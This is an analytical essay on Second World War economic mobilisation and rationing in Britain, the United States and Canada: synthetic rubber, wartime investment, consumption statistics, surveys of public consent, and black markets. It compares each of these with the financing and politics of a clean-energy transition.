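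The synthetic rubber programme lost more time after Pearl Harbor while officials decided which kind to make and Standard Oil held out for recognition of its patents. President Roosevelt appointed a Rubber Survey Committee under Bernard Baruch, who had led the War Industries Board in the First World War. In September 1942 the committee settled on Buna-S and recommended that the government make no more substitutions in its plans and authorise another 140,000 tons of annual capacity. The Defense Plant Corporation spent $700 million on 51 plants, which could make 845,000 tons. By May 1943 Standard Oil was operating its plant for butadiene, a key ingredient.

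Until these plants were ready, the country had to rely mostly on its rubber stocks. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* published the 1943 estimates of William Jeffers, the official in charge of rubber. The country had started the year with 443,000 tons, and he expected another 54,000 from imports and 254,000 from synthetic production. He put essential needs, most of them military, at 609,000 tons. That would leave 142,000 tons at the end of the year, less than three months' supply, so civilians could not expect many new tyres.

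Output of the synthetic rubber Buna-S rose from 3,721 tons in 1942 to 182,259 in 1943 and 670,268 in 1944, according to the Polymer Science Learning Center. By 1944 synthetic rubber had made up for the loss of natural rubber. The famous public salvage drives contributed much less. The country used only about 16 percent more reclaimed rubber in 1943 than in 1941, and about the same amount in other years. Most of it came from an established reclaim industry, and much of what families collected was unsuitable for tyres. Rockoff thinks the drives mainly improved morale.

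Once officials had chosen a type of synthetic rubber, the programme needed about two years to make up the rubber shortage, even though the chemistry was known and public money was almost unlimited. Synthetic rubber was not good enough to compete with natural rubber in peacetime until manufacturers introduced a new process in the late 1940s. The government kept most of the plants until the mid-1950s and then sold them at a small profit.

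### Contracts or public investment

Economists disagree about which measures mattered most. Rockoff gives most of the credit to the "gold rush" for government contracts. He thinks most of the planning agencies started too late to change the pattern the contracts had set. Bossie and Mason emphasise public investment. Military orders were already profitable in 1940, and New York banks had plenty of cash, but neither companies nor banks would risk enough money on new factories. Bossie and Mason conclude that the faster an economy has to change, the more the government must invest directly.

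The two accounts agree that the government had to take over the risk, and Rockoff includes publicly owned factories among the attractions of the gold rush. They disagree about whether a high enough price could have attracted private investment. The order of events supports Bossie and Mason, because officials had not wanted the government to own factories, yet it ended up owning a great many. But officials tried private investment while the United States was still at peace and might have stayed out of the war. Companies might have built more factories themselves once they could count on years of orders.

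Bossie and Mason add to McKibben's evidence that business resisted the mobilisation. Alfred Sloan, the chairman of General Motors, feared that public factories would keep operating after the war. He wondered whether winning the peace economically was as essential as winning the war.

Idle labour made the early part of the conversion easier. Unemployment averaged 11.3 percent in 1939, and another 5.9 percent of the labour force worked on federal relief projects. By 1941 these shares had fallen to 6 and 4 percent, and by 1944 unemployment was only 1.2 percent. Rockoff (1995), in *From Plowshares to Swords*, concluded that unemployed resources were important while the country was rearming but relatively unimportant once it was at war. After that, growth depended more on longer hours and on people changing jobs. The Pacific Coast gained 1.8 million people from other regions between April 1940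 and November 1943, mainly because its war plants paid well. A country that began a climate mobilisation near full employment would have to attract workers who already had jobs from the start.

The war did not raise productivity growth either. Field found that manufacturing productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1945, whereas Korhonen and Karvinen credit public investment with rapid productivity gains. Field attributes the fall mainly to sudden, radical changes in what factories made, and says the rubber shortage made it worse. His earlier work, which Rockoff cites, found no lasting jump in the efficiency of the whole economy. The extra output must therefore have come mostly from more labour and equipment.

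Field's findings give reason to doubt that a crash programme would pay for itself through greater efficiency. They may be less discouraging for clean energy, because the wartime changes were temporary. Workers who had learned to build bombers soon had to make something else, whereas battery manufacturers could use their experience for decades.

### From weapons to clean energy

Rockoff's optimism about energy projects depended on their using known technology, as much of clean energy now does. About 80 percent of the world's solar and wind power costs less than power from coal or gas, according to the International Energy Agency's *Deployment of clean energy technologies, materials and fuels*. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* describes the remaining challenge as "speed and delivery", but adds that industry and transport still depend heavily on fossil fuels.

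Where engineers still have to develop a cheap alternative, the Manhattan Project is a closer precedent than the aircraft industry. It produced an atomic bomb about two and a half years after work began at its Los Alamos laboratory, for about $2 billion. But the government would pay almost any price for the bomb, while an airline can't do the same for clean fuel because it has to cover its costs by selling tickets.

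Most other clean-energy producers also lack a single dependable customer. The wartime government ordered the bombers, paid for them and often owned the factory. The largest part of the world's spending on the energy transition now goes to electric vehicles and chargers, which accounted for $893 billion in 2025, according to the research company BloombergNEF (2026). That spending depends on the choices of millions of households and businesses. The IEA's *The financial choices shaping our energy futures* (2026) reports that commercial sources financed 85 percent of energy projects in advanced economies in 2025 and 67 percent in developing ones.

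Private investors can also cut back when the rules change. Investment in renewable energy fell by 9.5 percent in 2025 as new electricity market rules in China created uncertainty. Governments could guarantee sales, as the Defense Plant Corporation did for machine tools, but they would have to cover a much larger and more varied group of producers.

The wartime government mainly solved a shortage of factories. In clean energy, BloombergNEF reports overcapacity in every part of the supply chain. China accounts for most of the investment in these factories, so other countries may still want to build their own, and wind manufacturing could fall behind. But for solar panels and batteries, the world needs buyers and grid connections more urgently than it needs a new agency to finance factories, as the Defense Plant Corporation did.

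The war is a poor guide to closing old plants, because carmakers could return to their old business afterwards, while the owners of closed coal plants could not. The mobilisation also greatly increased fossil fuel use, and aviation fuel output alone grew 130-fold. The Energy Transitions Commission finds that most new energy infrastructure in many regions is already clean, and that the difficulty is shifting to retiring old assets, especially coal power plants in Asia. Building clean plants does not automatically close coal plants. In *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026), the IEA expects coal investment to reach $180 billion in 2026, the highest since 2012.

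### How the spending compares

American federal spending rose from 8–10 percent of output in the 1930s to an average of about 40 percent between 1942 and 1945, according to Bossie and Mason. Clean-energy investment is a far smaller share of output today, and would still be at the level net zero would require. The modern percentages below are based on annual output of about $117 trillion for the world and $30 trillion for the United States.

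| Spending | Amount per year | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| All US federal spending, 1942–45 | | about 40% of US output |
| US federal contracts for goods and services, wartime average | | 23% of US output |
| US energy-transition investment, 2025 | $378 billion | just over 1% of US output |
| World energy-transition investment, 2025 | $2.3 trillion | about 2% of world output |
| Estimated world need, 2025–30 | $5.6 trillion | nearly 5% of world output |

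The investment totals and the estimate of need are both BloombergNEF's, the latter from a study that Argus Media reported in *Proven tech focus of 2024 transition investment* (2025). The estimate is the investment consistent with reaching net zero emissions by mid-century, and it rises to $7.6 trillion a year for 2031–35. BloombergNEF's main forecast is that investment will average $2.9 trillion a year over the next five years, about half the need. The IEA, which counts somewhat different things, expects $2.2 trillion to go to clean energy, grids and efficiency in 2026, and $1.2 trillion to oil, gas and coal. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), a Carbon Brief article on the agency's latest outlook, reports that the world's carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but that warming is still on course to reach at least 2.4°C this century.

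The wartime percentages make the climate task look easier than it is. Much of the war budget went on soldiers' pay and on weapons that the forces used up, so the cost of the factories is a better match for energy investment. Rockoff quotes an estimate of about $29 billion for wartime manufacturing buildings and equipment, public and private. By his output figures, that was about 3 percent of US output from 1941 to 1945. The estimated investment needed for clean energy is a larger share of output, and it would continue for decades.

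Only part of the $5.6 trillion would be an extra burden. The world already spends about two-fifths of that amount, and some of the money pays for electric cars that people buy instead of petrol ones. Reaching the full amount would mean moving roughly another 3 percent of world output into clean energy. This is a much smaller shift than the war required, although governments would have to persuade private investors to make most of it.

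Wartime investment could also change direction much faster than energy investment can today. The US government awarded contracts for the Big Inch, a pipeline from the Texas oil fields to the East Coast, in July 1942, and oil was flowing by the following February. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) estimates that decisions made well before this year's Middle East conflict determined about three-quarters of 2026 energy investment.

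## Consumption statistics: how much civilians gave up

British civilians bought between 15 and 20 percent less per person in 1941 than in 1938, measured at prewar prices, and their purchases were still below the 1938 level in 1944. Americans bought more per person in 1943 and 1944 than in 1939. Both findings come from a joint British, American and Canadian report of 1945. Economists still dispute the American finding, which affects how far the United States can support the consent claim.

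### The case for American prosperity

Mason and Bossie (2020), in *Public Spending as an Engine of Growth and Equality*, calculate that annual US military production rose between 1940 and 1944 by an amount equal to 80 percent of total prewar output. Civilian production fell by only about 10 percent of prewar output, almost entirely in investment and non-military government work. Military leaders had thought a drop in civilian consumption was inevitable, and some thought it desirable.

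The government may have spared civilians partly by giving the army more time. The Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of Lacey's history of wartime planning, describes a dispute in 1942 over whether the Allies could invade Europe the following year. Simon Kuznets, an economist at the War Production Board, allowed for civilian needs and calculated that the country lacked the materials and workers to equip the forces in time. The army's chief supply officer wanted Kuznets's report hidden. The economists won, and the government gave itself longer to meet its production goals.

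Measuring consumption in physical quantities avoids many of the problems of measuring prices. Americans' meat consumption rose from 142 pounds per person in 1940 to 154 pounds per civilian in 1944. Civilians bought about 5 percent more shoes a year in 1942–44 than in 1941, even though shoes were rationed from early 1943. They consumed less sugar and butter, and less coffee while it was rationed, but more ice cream.

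Consumers lost most in durable goods such as cars and refrigerators. Purchases of these halved between 1941 and 1945, but they had made up only 13 percent of consumer spending. People kept their old cars running, and the number of cars at least thirteen years old more than doubled between 1941 and 1947. The share of spending on buses, trains and taxis rose by more than half.

Goods could be rationed even when they were plentiful. By Mason and Bossie's figures, total civilian wages and salaries were 170 percent higher in 1944 than in 1940, while consumption was perhaps 5 percent higher. Demand could therefore exceed supply, and a butcher could run out of meat even with more to sell than before the war.

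### Higgs's objection

Higgs (1992), in *Wartime Prosperity?*, argues that American consumers became worse off during the war and that faulty price indexes conceal the decline. Statisticians estimate real consumption by dividing what people spent by a price index. The wartime index largely missed black-market prices and hidden price increases such as reductions in quality, which would make the index too low and the estimate of consumption too high.

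Suppose an American spent $100 in 1941 and $120 in 1943, which is close to the actual increase per person. Whether he bought more or less in 1943 depends on how much prices had risen.

| Rise in prices, 1941–43 | Calculation | Purchases in 1943, at 1941 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | $120 ÷ 1.15 | $104, a rise of 4 percent |
| 28 percent | $120 ÷ 1.28 | $94, a fall of 6 percent |

The 15 percent figure is invented for illustration. The 28 percent figure comes from a price index by the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, which Higgs prefers to the official one. The official series fall between these two cases and imply that consumption per person hardly changed between 1941 and 1944.

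Economists who have studied the official indexes agree that they understated wartime inflation but disagree about how much. For 1944, Geofrey Mills and Rockoff put the error at 4.9 percent, Friedman and Schwartz at 7.7 percent, and Kuznets at 13.4 percent. All three estimates cover prices across the whole economy, including weapons, so it is risky to apply them to groceries and clothes. Higgs acknowledges the same problem with the index he uses, which he thinks probably still understates the rise in consumer prices because weapons prices rose much less.

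The choice of starting year matters about as much as the choice of index. Higgs estimates that consumption per person in 1944 was 6 percent lower than in 1941 but 2 percent higher than in 1939. The economic historian Price Fishback writes in a VoxEU column that Americans consumed less throughout the war than in 1940. In Higgs's series, however, consumption per person was the same in 1942 as in 1940, and higher in 1945.

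Mason and Bossie concede that purchases fell during the most intense phase of the war, especially in 1943, but say the proper comparison is with the preceding ten years of depression. That comparison is reasonable for judging whether the war brought prosperity, but 1941 seems a better base for judging sacrifice, because people had to give up what they had recently gained. Even compared with 1941, the loss was modest, and Higgs himself thinks civilians were probably better off on average than in the 1930s.

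Higgs is more persuasive about costs that consumption series leave out. Many Americans were working harder for roughly the same amount of consumption. The average working week in manufacturing rose from 38 hours in 1940 to 45 in 1944, and the rate of disabling injuries rose by more than 30 percent between 1940 and 1943. Migrants to the war plants often had to live in crowded housing, and shoppers spent hours looking for goods.

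Members of the armed forces gave up far more than civilians did. In the last year of the war they made up 18 percent of the labour force, and most were conscripts. Fishback estimates that their pay, including food and lodging, was typically about two-thirds of what an unskilled worker earned at home. More than 400,000 died. Because so many people were in the forces, there were almost five million fewer civilians in 1944 than in 1941, so consumption per civilian rose faster than consumption per head of the whole population. Higgs found it unsettling to count this as a gain in welfare.

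### Britain, Canada and the United States compared

The 1945 report came from the Combined Production and Resources Board, through which the three governments coordinated war production. Copeland, Jacobson and Clyman (1947) explained its methods and weaknesses in *Problems of International Comparisons of Income and Product*. Copeland had chaired the committee that prepared the report. The labour force shares below come from *Impact of War*, an October 1945 newspaper account of the report.

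| | Britain | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer purchases per person | Down 15–20% from 1938 to 1941, then slightly lower until 1944 | Up 10–15% from 1939 to 1943–44 | Up 10–15% from 1939 to 1943–44 |
| War spending as a share of output, 1943–44 | About half | 40–45% | About half |
| Share of labour force in the forces or civil defence | 22% | 18% | 16% |

Measuring from 1939 overstates the wartime rise in consumption in the United States and Canada, because so many of their people were out of work that year. The committee considered 1941 a closer match for Britain in 1938. Measured from 1941, purchases per person in both countries stayed level. The committee estimated that the British had bought 10 to 20 percent less per person than Americans before the war. Combining these ranges suggests that by 1944 British purchases per person were about 55 to 70 percent of the American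 level.

Canada devoted about the same share of its output to the war as Britain did, yet its people consumed more than before the war. The size of a war effort therefore doesn't determine how much civilians lose. *The Civilian Economy*, another chapter of the British official history, attributes much of the difference to total output growing more in North America and to Britain's dependence on imports.

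### What the British went without

The British losses were very uneven. Official statistics give these totals for the whole country, in millions of pounds at 1938 prices.

| | 1938 | 1941 | 1944 | Change, 1938–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private motoring | 127 | 30 | 8 | −94% |
| Household goods | 288 | 163 | 100 | −65% |
| Clothing | 446 | 275 | 275 | −38% |
| Food | 1,287 | 1,036 | 1,120 | −13% |
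| Alcoholic drinks | 285 | 287 | 274 | −4% |
| Fuel and light | 197 | 205 | 193 | −2% |
| Rent, rates and water | 491 | 502 | 503 | +2% |
| Books, newspapers and magazines | 64 | 61 | 73 | +14% |
| Travel | 163 | 148 | 188 | +15% |
| Tobacco | 177 | 196 | 205 | +16% |

The 13 percent fall in food consumption is a fall in the value of the food, not necessarily in the amount people ate. A family that replaced meat with cheaper potatoes consumed less by this measure even if it was just as full. Some of the increase in travel and smoking came from the many Allied servicemen stationed in Britain.

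The government protected some of these goods. It resisted large cuts in food because it feared for people's health and ability to work. In March 1942, when ships were in severely short supply, the minister in charge of trade said that the country would have to import 112,000 tons of tobacco that year to meet demand, and the government decided to keep smokers supplied. That spring it cut the clothing ration by about a quarter, which left adults buying roughly half as many clothes as before the war.

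Shortages of small things could also wear people down. By the autumn of 1941 pans, kettles and buckets were so scarce that the government allowed manufacturers to make only essential types. From 1942 potteries could supply the home market only with undecorated crockery, and new furniture went to people with a special need, such as newlyweds and families who had lost their homes in air raids. Parents struggled to find prams and rubber teats because officials had not expected the birth rate to rise.

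Total purchases changed little after 1941, but daily life probably kept getting worse, because families could manage for only a year or two with the saucepans and sheets they already owned. By 1943 and 1944, according to the passages of the report that Copeland and colleagues quote, British homes held many clothes and linens that even wartime Americans would have considered worn out.

The worst omission from the figures is the decline in housing conditions. The committee counted occupied homes and their rental value, so it recorded no loss when a house became damp or two families had to share it. At the end of 1942 about 300,000 British families were living in houses that the authorities had condemned as slums or would normally have condemned. Another 2½ million were in bombed houses that had received only emergency repairs.

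### Who gained and who lost

Average consumption can fall while many poor people become better off. An American who left a relief project for an aircraft plant could feed his family much better than before, even if Higgs is right about the average. Higgs accepts this, noting that incomes became more equal and that, with rationing and price control, many people at the bottom could consume more. He mentions Black migrants from the rural South who found industrial jobs in the North and West.

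*In a war on climate change, America can have solar panels*, an article in The Week based on Mason and Bossie's work, reports that the shares of income going to the top 1 percent and the top 10 percent each fell by about a third. Mason and Bossie attribute this to a labour shortage, which let the lowest-paid workers bargain for higher pay, rather than to taxes, which rose steeply for everyone and became less progressive overall. Fishback calculates that six times as many households paid income tax as before. A family of four started paying at an income of $600 a year, well below an estimated poverty line of $993.

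Prices rose by about 5 percent a year on the official measure and 9 percent on the alternative one, so Americans whose incomes did not keep up, such as pensioners on fixed incomes, would have become steadily poorer. People who already had secure, well-paid jobs had less to gain from full employment and more reason to miss being able to buy new cars.

Britain's policy of fair shares seems to have worked reasonably well in the shops. MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46* reproduces a government survey that asked households whether they had tried to buy various goods and whether they had succeeded. The answers differed little between households on more than £5 a week and those on less. Poorer families were somewhat more likely to be looking for household goods, perhaps because they had owned fewer before.

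Income still affected what people ate. Another survey on MOI Digital found that families with lower wages ate less of most vegetables, which were not rationed, but more turnips. Anyone who could afford restaurants could also eat there without giving up coupons. In 1942 public unease about luxury meals led the government to limit the number of courses and set a maximum charge of 5s. A meal at that price cost about four times as much as a week's meat ration.

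### Effects on health

The British diet became duller but not seriously deficient. The Combined Production and Resources Board found that people had to make substantial changes to what they ate, but that their nutrient intake generally held up. Subsidised milk helped those most at risk.

Some limits may even have improved health. *Exposure to sugar rationing in the first 1000 days of life protected against chronic disease* (Gracner, Boone and Gertler, *Science*, 2024) used the end of British sugar rationing in September 1953 as a natural experiment. Adults' sugar consumption quickly rose from about 40 grams a day to about 80. Children conceived shortly before and after the change had very different amounts of sugar early in life but grew up in otherwise similar conditions.

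The researchers used the medical records of volunteers in the UK Biobank health study to compare about 60,000 people born between October 1951 and March 1956. Those who had spent their early life under rationing had about a 35 percent lower risk of type 2 diabetes and about a 20 percent lower risk of high blood pressure. Among those who developed these diseases, diabetes began about four years later and high blood pressure about two years later. Rationing during pregnancy alone accounted for about a third of the reduction in risk.

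This is good evidence about sugar in early childhood, though volunteers for health studies tend to be healthier than other people, and the government was also ending controls on other foods around that time. It is not evidence that the wartime diet was better in every respect. The benefit also did not help win consent for rationing, because nobody knew about it for decades. The sudden doubling of consumption suggests that people had been eating much less sugar than they wanted.

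### Which country tested consent

Mason and Bossie conclude from the American record that a crash programme to cut emissions need not lower living standards. Whether that holds depends on how much spare capacity the economy has. The multiplier is the amount by which total output rises for each extra dollar the government spends. When it is below 1, some of the spending displaces private activity. Robert Gordon and Robert Krenn, as reported by VoxEU, estimate that the multiplier was 1.8 while the economy still had idle workers and factories, and 0.88 once manufacturing reached capacity in late 1941.

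The Week argued in 2020 that the United States again had plenty of unused economic capacity, because output had been about 15 percent below its earlier trend even before the pandemic. With that much spare capacity, a government might be able to build a clean energy system without asking most people to consume less.

During the war American civilians accepted the loss of particular goods, going without new cars for more than three years and putting up with crowded buses. But most were earning more than ever and could save for a car after the war. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence of how they would have responded to a lasting fall in their standard of living.

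Britain's acceptance of lower consumption is better evidence than America's. Rockoff studied the American economy, but he thinks Europe and Japan are in some respects a closer parallel to an economy under environmental stress. British civilians' purchases fell by 15 to 20 percent within three years. Randers and Gilding expected their climate plan, which is among the most demanding, to lower average disposable income by only 5 to 10 percent.

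Even so, the British mostly gave up things they could put off buying. Household goods, clothing and motoring accounted for almost three-quarters of the total fall in the categories that shrank between 1938 and 1944. The end of private motoring affected only a minority, because before the war the British used cars about a fifth as much per person as Americans did. A similar restriction in a rich country today would disrupt far more people's lives.

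## Wartime surveys: what people said about rationing

In the early summer of 1942, 91 percent of British housewives told government interviewers that they approved of rationing, and 4 percent disapproved. Answers like these are the most direct evidence for the claim that people consented to rationing, because consumption statistics don't measure whether people minded what they lost.

The interviewers worked for the Wartime Social Survey, a government organisation that studied people's habits and attitudes on behalf of ministries. It carried out forty inquiries into food between February 1942 and October 1943, according to its introduction on MOI Digital. For each inquiry, trained investigators usually interviewed 2,000 to 5,000 people at home or at work. The organisers chose samples that matched the mix of regions, ages and occupations in the group they were studying.

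### An approval rate of 100 percent

The Wartime Social Survey's *Attitudes to Rationing*, a later summary of several inquiries, gives an even higher figure. It reports that all 4,577 people asked about food rationing at the beginning of 1942 approved of it in principle, but the original reports show that approval was not unanimous.

The figure almost certainly comes from combining two inquiries made that June and July, whose samples total exactly 4,577. The results below for the general population come from the Wartime Social Survey's *Food Rationing (i)*, and those for housewives come from its *Food Schemes (ii)*.

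| | General population | Housewives |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 9–26 June 1942 | 24 June–11 July 1942 |
| Sample | 2,047 | 2,530 |
| Question | "What do you think about food rationing?" | Whether they approved or disapproved of each named scheme |
| Approved | 53.8% | 90.6% |
| Disapproved or dissatisfied | 14.4% | 4.4% |
| Other answers | 26.7% had enough or could manage; 5.1% unclear or no opinion | 5.0% doubtful |

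Overall, about 74 percent of the 4,577 clearly approved and about 9 percent disapproved or complained. The summary seems to assume that people who complained about small rations or unfair treatment still accepted the principle. Many of them may have, but they had not said so.

The wording of the question explains much of the gap between 54 and 91 percent. Investigators first asked the housewives which wartime food arrangements were good and which were bad. Only 17.6 percent named rationing as a good one, and 2.1 percent as a bad one. Most could not think of an answer, so the investigators then asked about seven schemes by name. Much of the 91 percent therefore came from people who approved of rationing only when it was mentioned to them.

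Of the 623 housewives in the general sample, 55 percent approved of rationing and another 30 percent said that they were satisfied or could manage. The surveyors added these groups together and concluded that the two inquiries agreed closely. The combined figure is a reasonable measure of acceptance, but not of enthusiasm, since some of the women said only that they could manage.

### Equal shares and the trouble with oranges

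When investigators asked the housewives why they approved of rationing, 63 percent of all those sampled said that everyone got a fair share. Another 24 percent called rationing necessary or the best possible arrangement. In the general sample, which was not asked for reasons, only 12 percent volunteered that rationing was a fair way to distribute food. Some of the housewives may have been repeating the government's slogan.

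The surveyors believed that memories of the First World War also influenced views of rationing. People remembered its queues, rising prices and under-the-counter deals, and saw rationing as the only way to keep up supplies. The summary gives no figures for this, so it is best treated as the surveyors' impression from many conversations.

The seven schemes were not equally popular.

| Scheme | In favour | Unsure | Against |
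|---|---|---|---|
| Rationing | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Points rationing | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| Price control | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| Milk, with priority for children and others in need | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| Wheatmeal bread | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| Oranges for young children first | 47% | 14% | 39% |
| British Restaurants | 40% | 56% | 4% |

Most housewives had no opinion of British Restaurants, which were cheap public canteens, because they had never eaten in one. Many people disliked the taste of the greyish wheatmeal loaf. Complaints about the orange scheme are more revealing, because they were about how the fruit was shared out. Shops had to reserve each delivery for a week for families with a young child's ration book. In the survey reports, these children are usually called the under-fives, although the age limit was six.

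The surveyors noted that this was the only scheme without watertight regulations. Once the week was over, shopkeepers had a good deal of freedom. In November 1941 an MP complained in Parliament that shops were refusing oranges to older children while selling them to adults who were good customers. The junior food minister replied that the ministry had "asked" retailers to give children preference (Hansard, 1941).

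People who opposed the scheme complained more about whom it left out, most often older children, than about its loose rules. The Ministry of Information's *Reasons Advanced for Approval or Disapproval* reports that, of the 2,999 housewives surveyed in December 1941, nearly 44 percent opposed the scheme because it left somebody out, while fewer than 5 percent blamed the way shops distributed the fruit. Poorer families tended to have more older children, and the Ministry's *The Reception of the Scheme* puts approval at 44 percent in the poorest group and 59 percent in the richest.

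Milk, like oranges, went first to young children, yet 69 percent of housewives without children approved of the arrangement. They still received some milk, whereas they might get no oranges at all. People seem to have accepted unequal shares when the reason was clear and nobody went without. Reactions to the orange scheme are therefore better evidence that people wanted everyone to get a share than that they wanted strict rules.

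Disapproval of the scheme also fell, from 49 percent in December 1941 to 39 percent the following summer, while approval hardly changed and more people became doubtful. The surveyors concluded that people resisted a new measure less once they were used to it.

### The limits of goodwill

People could approve of rationing without wanting smaller rations. In January and February 1943, investigators asked roughly 2,650 people whether the government should cut any of the rations to save shipping space. In MOI Digital's copy of the results, 62 percent said no, 20 percent said yes and 18 percent did not know. The 20 percent slightly overstates support for cutting rations, because it includes some people who wanted to cut bread, which was not rationed. Cheese was the most common choice for a cut, at a time when the cheese ration was double its usual size.

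The same inquiry found that a quarter of people wanted more foods rationed. They usually suggested fish, which they hoped rationing would make easier to get, or bread, which they thought was plentiful. Neither group expected to eat less as a result. About half of the 2,944 housewives in the Wartime Social Survey's *Food Schemes (i)*, an inquiry of May and June 1942, wanted rationing to continue after the war.

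People who oppose a cut in advance may still put up with it when it comes. In the autumn of 1940 an official in Cardiff reported that people had accepted a smaller butter ration "philosophically though regretfully", according to a document on MOI Digital. But the 1943 answers are a reason not to treat support for a rationing system as permission to keep tightening it.

Manual workers were the least satisfied. These are the answers to the open question of June 1942, by occupation.

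| Occupation | Approved of the idea | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy industry | 37% | 30% |
| Outdoor and other heavy work | 43% | 29% |
| Light industry | 47% | 12% |
| Housewives | 55% | 11% |
| Clerical and distributive | 66% | 8% |
| Professional and managerial | 68% | 7% |

Some of these groups were small, with only 150 people in heavy industry, but the pattern is too strong to be chance. Most dissatisfied people said they did not get enough. When investigators asked in 1942 and 1943 which scarce food people most wanted more of, 36 percent of farm, mining and building workers chose meat, compared with 11 percent of housewives. A miner and a clerk received much the same meat ration, but the miner needed more food. An equal carbon allowance could provoke a similar complaint from people with draughty houses or long journeys to work.

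Although rations were equal, poorer housewives were more likely to spend time queueing. The Ministry of Information's *Opinion on Queueing* reported that in December 1941, 24 percent of the poorest housewives had queued during the previous week, compared with 6 percent of the richest.

### Letters, diaries and opinion polls

The Ministry of Information's Home Intelligence division also compiled regular reports on public feeling, using information from its regional officers, the police, the BBC and the censors who opened private letters. It warned readers that the reports recorded opinion, not fact.

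The reports contain much more anger than the surveys do, mainly about unfairness. The Ministry of Information's *Home Intelligence Weekly Report No. 37* (June 1941) describes demands for "more equality of sacrifice everywhere" and a queue in Sheffield that began at six in the morning. It also records the first definite suggestions that the very poor might not be getting enough to eat.

By March 1942 Britain had lost Singapore, and officials thought the public was more depressed than at any time since the war began. Yet in the Ministry of Information's *Home Intelligence Division Weekly Report No. 75* (1942) they judged that people would bear any sacrifice if the burden was "fairly borne by all", an early description of conditional consent. The same report warned that people found most rations barely adequate and would complain if they were cut.

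A week later, the Ministry of Information's *Home Intelligence Division Weekly Report No. 76* (1942) found that people wanted the government to give orders instead of making appeals. They had welcomed the end of the basic petrol ration as a sign that the government was at last doing something. This sacrifice was easy for most people to support, however, because only about one family in ten owned a car.

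Mass-Observation, an independent research organisation founded in 1936, relied less on formal interviews. Its volunteers kept diaries and noted what they saw and overheard. Each December it asked them to name the main inconveniences of the war. *Half the Battle* (Mackay, 2002) reports that food came second to the blackout in 1940 and 1941 but had dropped to fourth by 1943. In March 1942, 77 percent of the women Mass-Observation questioned felt the food situation was better than they had expected and that they were managing well.

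Clothes rationing was less popular. A well-off woman could use her coupons on a coat that would last for years, while a poorer one gave up the same number for a coat that soon wore out. Mackay finds persistent complaints that this was not fair shares. In June 1941, the month clothes rationing began, Mass-Observation noted a "considerable lack of cheerful sacrifice".

One of its diarists, Nella Last, a housewife in Barrow-in-Furness, held both opinions at once. According to History Revealed, she called the rationing system "a farce" in 1942 because many people got more than their share. But she also thought that coupons, which she disliked, were the only fair way to prevent grabbing, so a survey interviewer would probably have recorded her simply as approving.

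A British Gallup poll in May 1942 gave a similar impression, with 79 percent of respondents saying Lord Woolton was doing a good job as Minister of Food and 12 percent saying he was not. The answers partly reflected his likeable personality and skill at publicity, so they are only indirect evidence of what people thought about rationing.

American polling organisations carried out more than 400 national surveys between 1936 and 1945, and officials used polls to track public feeling about rationing. Pollsters also asked about keeping petrol rationing in peacetime, the subject of Olmsted's *Should We Continue Rationing Gasoline After the War?* But even strong American support would be weaker evidence of consent than British support, because Americans' total consumption hardly fell.

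### How far to trust the answers

A housewife in 1942 had reasons to be careful about what she told a government surveyor. She saw posters and heard broadcasts that described rationing as fair, and complaining in wartime could seem unpatriotic. When news spread that Ministry of Food survey workers were weighing the food in people's homes, many people, especially middle-class women, regarded the survey as "a kind of Gestapo". People with extra food at home therefore had a reason to say they approved of rationing.

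Politeness or fear may have raised the 91 percent figure, but the same housewives who praised rationing told the same investigators that they disliked the bread and the orange scheme. If they had simply been giving safe answers, they would have praised those as well.

A more serious problem is that the questions were vague. A person who "approved of rationing" could have liked it, thought it better than no rationing, or stopped thinking about it. Investigators asked housewives why they approved, but many of the answers were obvious or only repeated that they approved. The investigators never asked how far rations could be cut before people stopped supporting rationing.

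Interviews could not show whether people kept to the rules. A shopper could sincerely believe in fair shares and still accept an extra half-pound of butter from the grocer. Stephen Taylor, the head of Home Intelligence, wrote in October 1941 that the ultimate measure of morale was what a person did, not what he thought or said.

### The dispute over morale

The surveys are evidence in a larger debate about whether wartime Britain was as united as people later remembered. Richard Titmuss's 1950 volume of the official history described a population that had adapted to the war with resilience and solidarity, and most historians agreed for the next two decades. But his evidence about morale came from evacuation and air raids, and he wrote much less about the long years of shortage that followed.

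Angus Calder's *The People's War* (1969) drew attention to looting, strikes, black markets and hostility to evacuees, though Calder still believed morale had held. Later critics were harsher. Clive Ponting argued in 1990 that the heroic picture of 1940 was little more than propaganda, and that people had carried on because they had no alternative. In *Civilian Morale in Britain During the Second World War*, Mackay (2003) recalls a television programme in which the historian Nick Tiratsoo called wartime solidarity a myth. Tiratsoo contrasted most people's rations with the luxury meals of a few, and the shelters of London's East End with those at the Dorchester hotel.

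Mackay thinks these critics are right about many of the facts but wrong about how typical they were. He complains that Ponting described the high living of the rich but left out the surge in volunteering and the fall in days lost to strikes. Mackay concludes that the evidence justifies "a qualification rather than an overturning" of the traditional view. Most people cooperated, but few with much enthusiasm. He considers committed volunteers such as Nella Last unusual, and thinks most others put up with the war because they wanted to win it.

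The survey evidence on rationing fits Mackay's version better than the other two. People opposed ration cuts by three to one, which a nation of eager volunteers would not have done. Only 4 percent disapproved of rationing, and that share would probably have been higher if propaganda alone had held the country together. The quarter of the general sample who said only that they had enough or could manage sound very much like the people Mackay describes.

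Ponting's point that people had no alternative is harder to answer. Mackay replies that they were also angry at the enemy and attached to their way of life. This convincingly explains why they wanted to go on fighting, but it does not show that they would have chosen rationing if they had been free to refuse it. Britain held no general election between 1935 and July 1945, so for most of the war voters had no chance to replace the government that rationed them. A peacetime government that rationed carbon would have to face an election within a few years.

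## Black markets and strikes: what people did

Almost everyone in Britain broke the rules to some extent during rationing, according to *Black Market Britain 1939-55*, Bernard Porter's review of Mark Roodhouse's history in the London Review of Books. Yet nine in ten housewives told interviewers that they approved of rationing. Both can be true if most offences were small, so it matters how far people were willing to break the rules.

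### Spare coupons for sale

The largest British trade in coupons was in clothing coupons, although people could not legally pass them on outside their own household. A poor family with several children received coupons for each child but often could not afford enough clothes to use them all. Roodhouse describes mothers selling spare coupons to other factory workers and to the middle-class women whose houses they cleaned.

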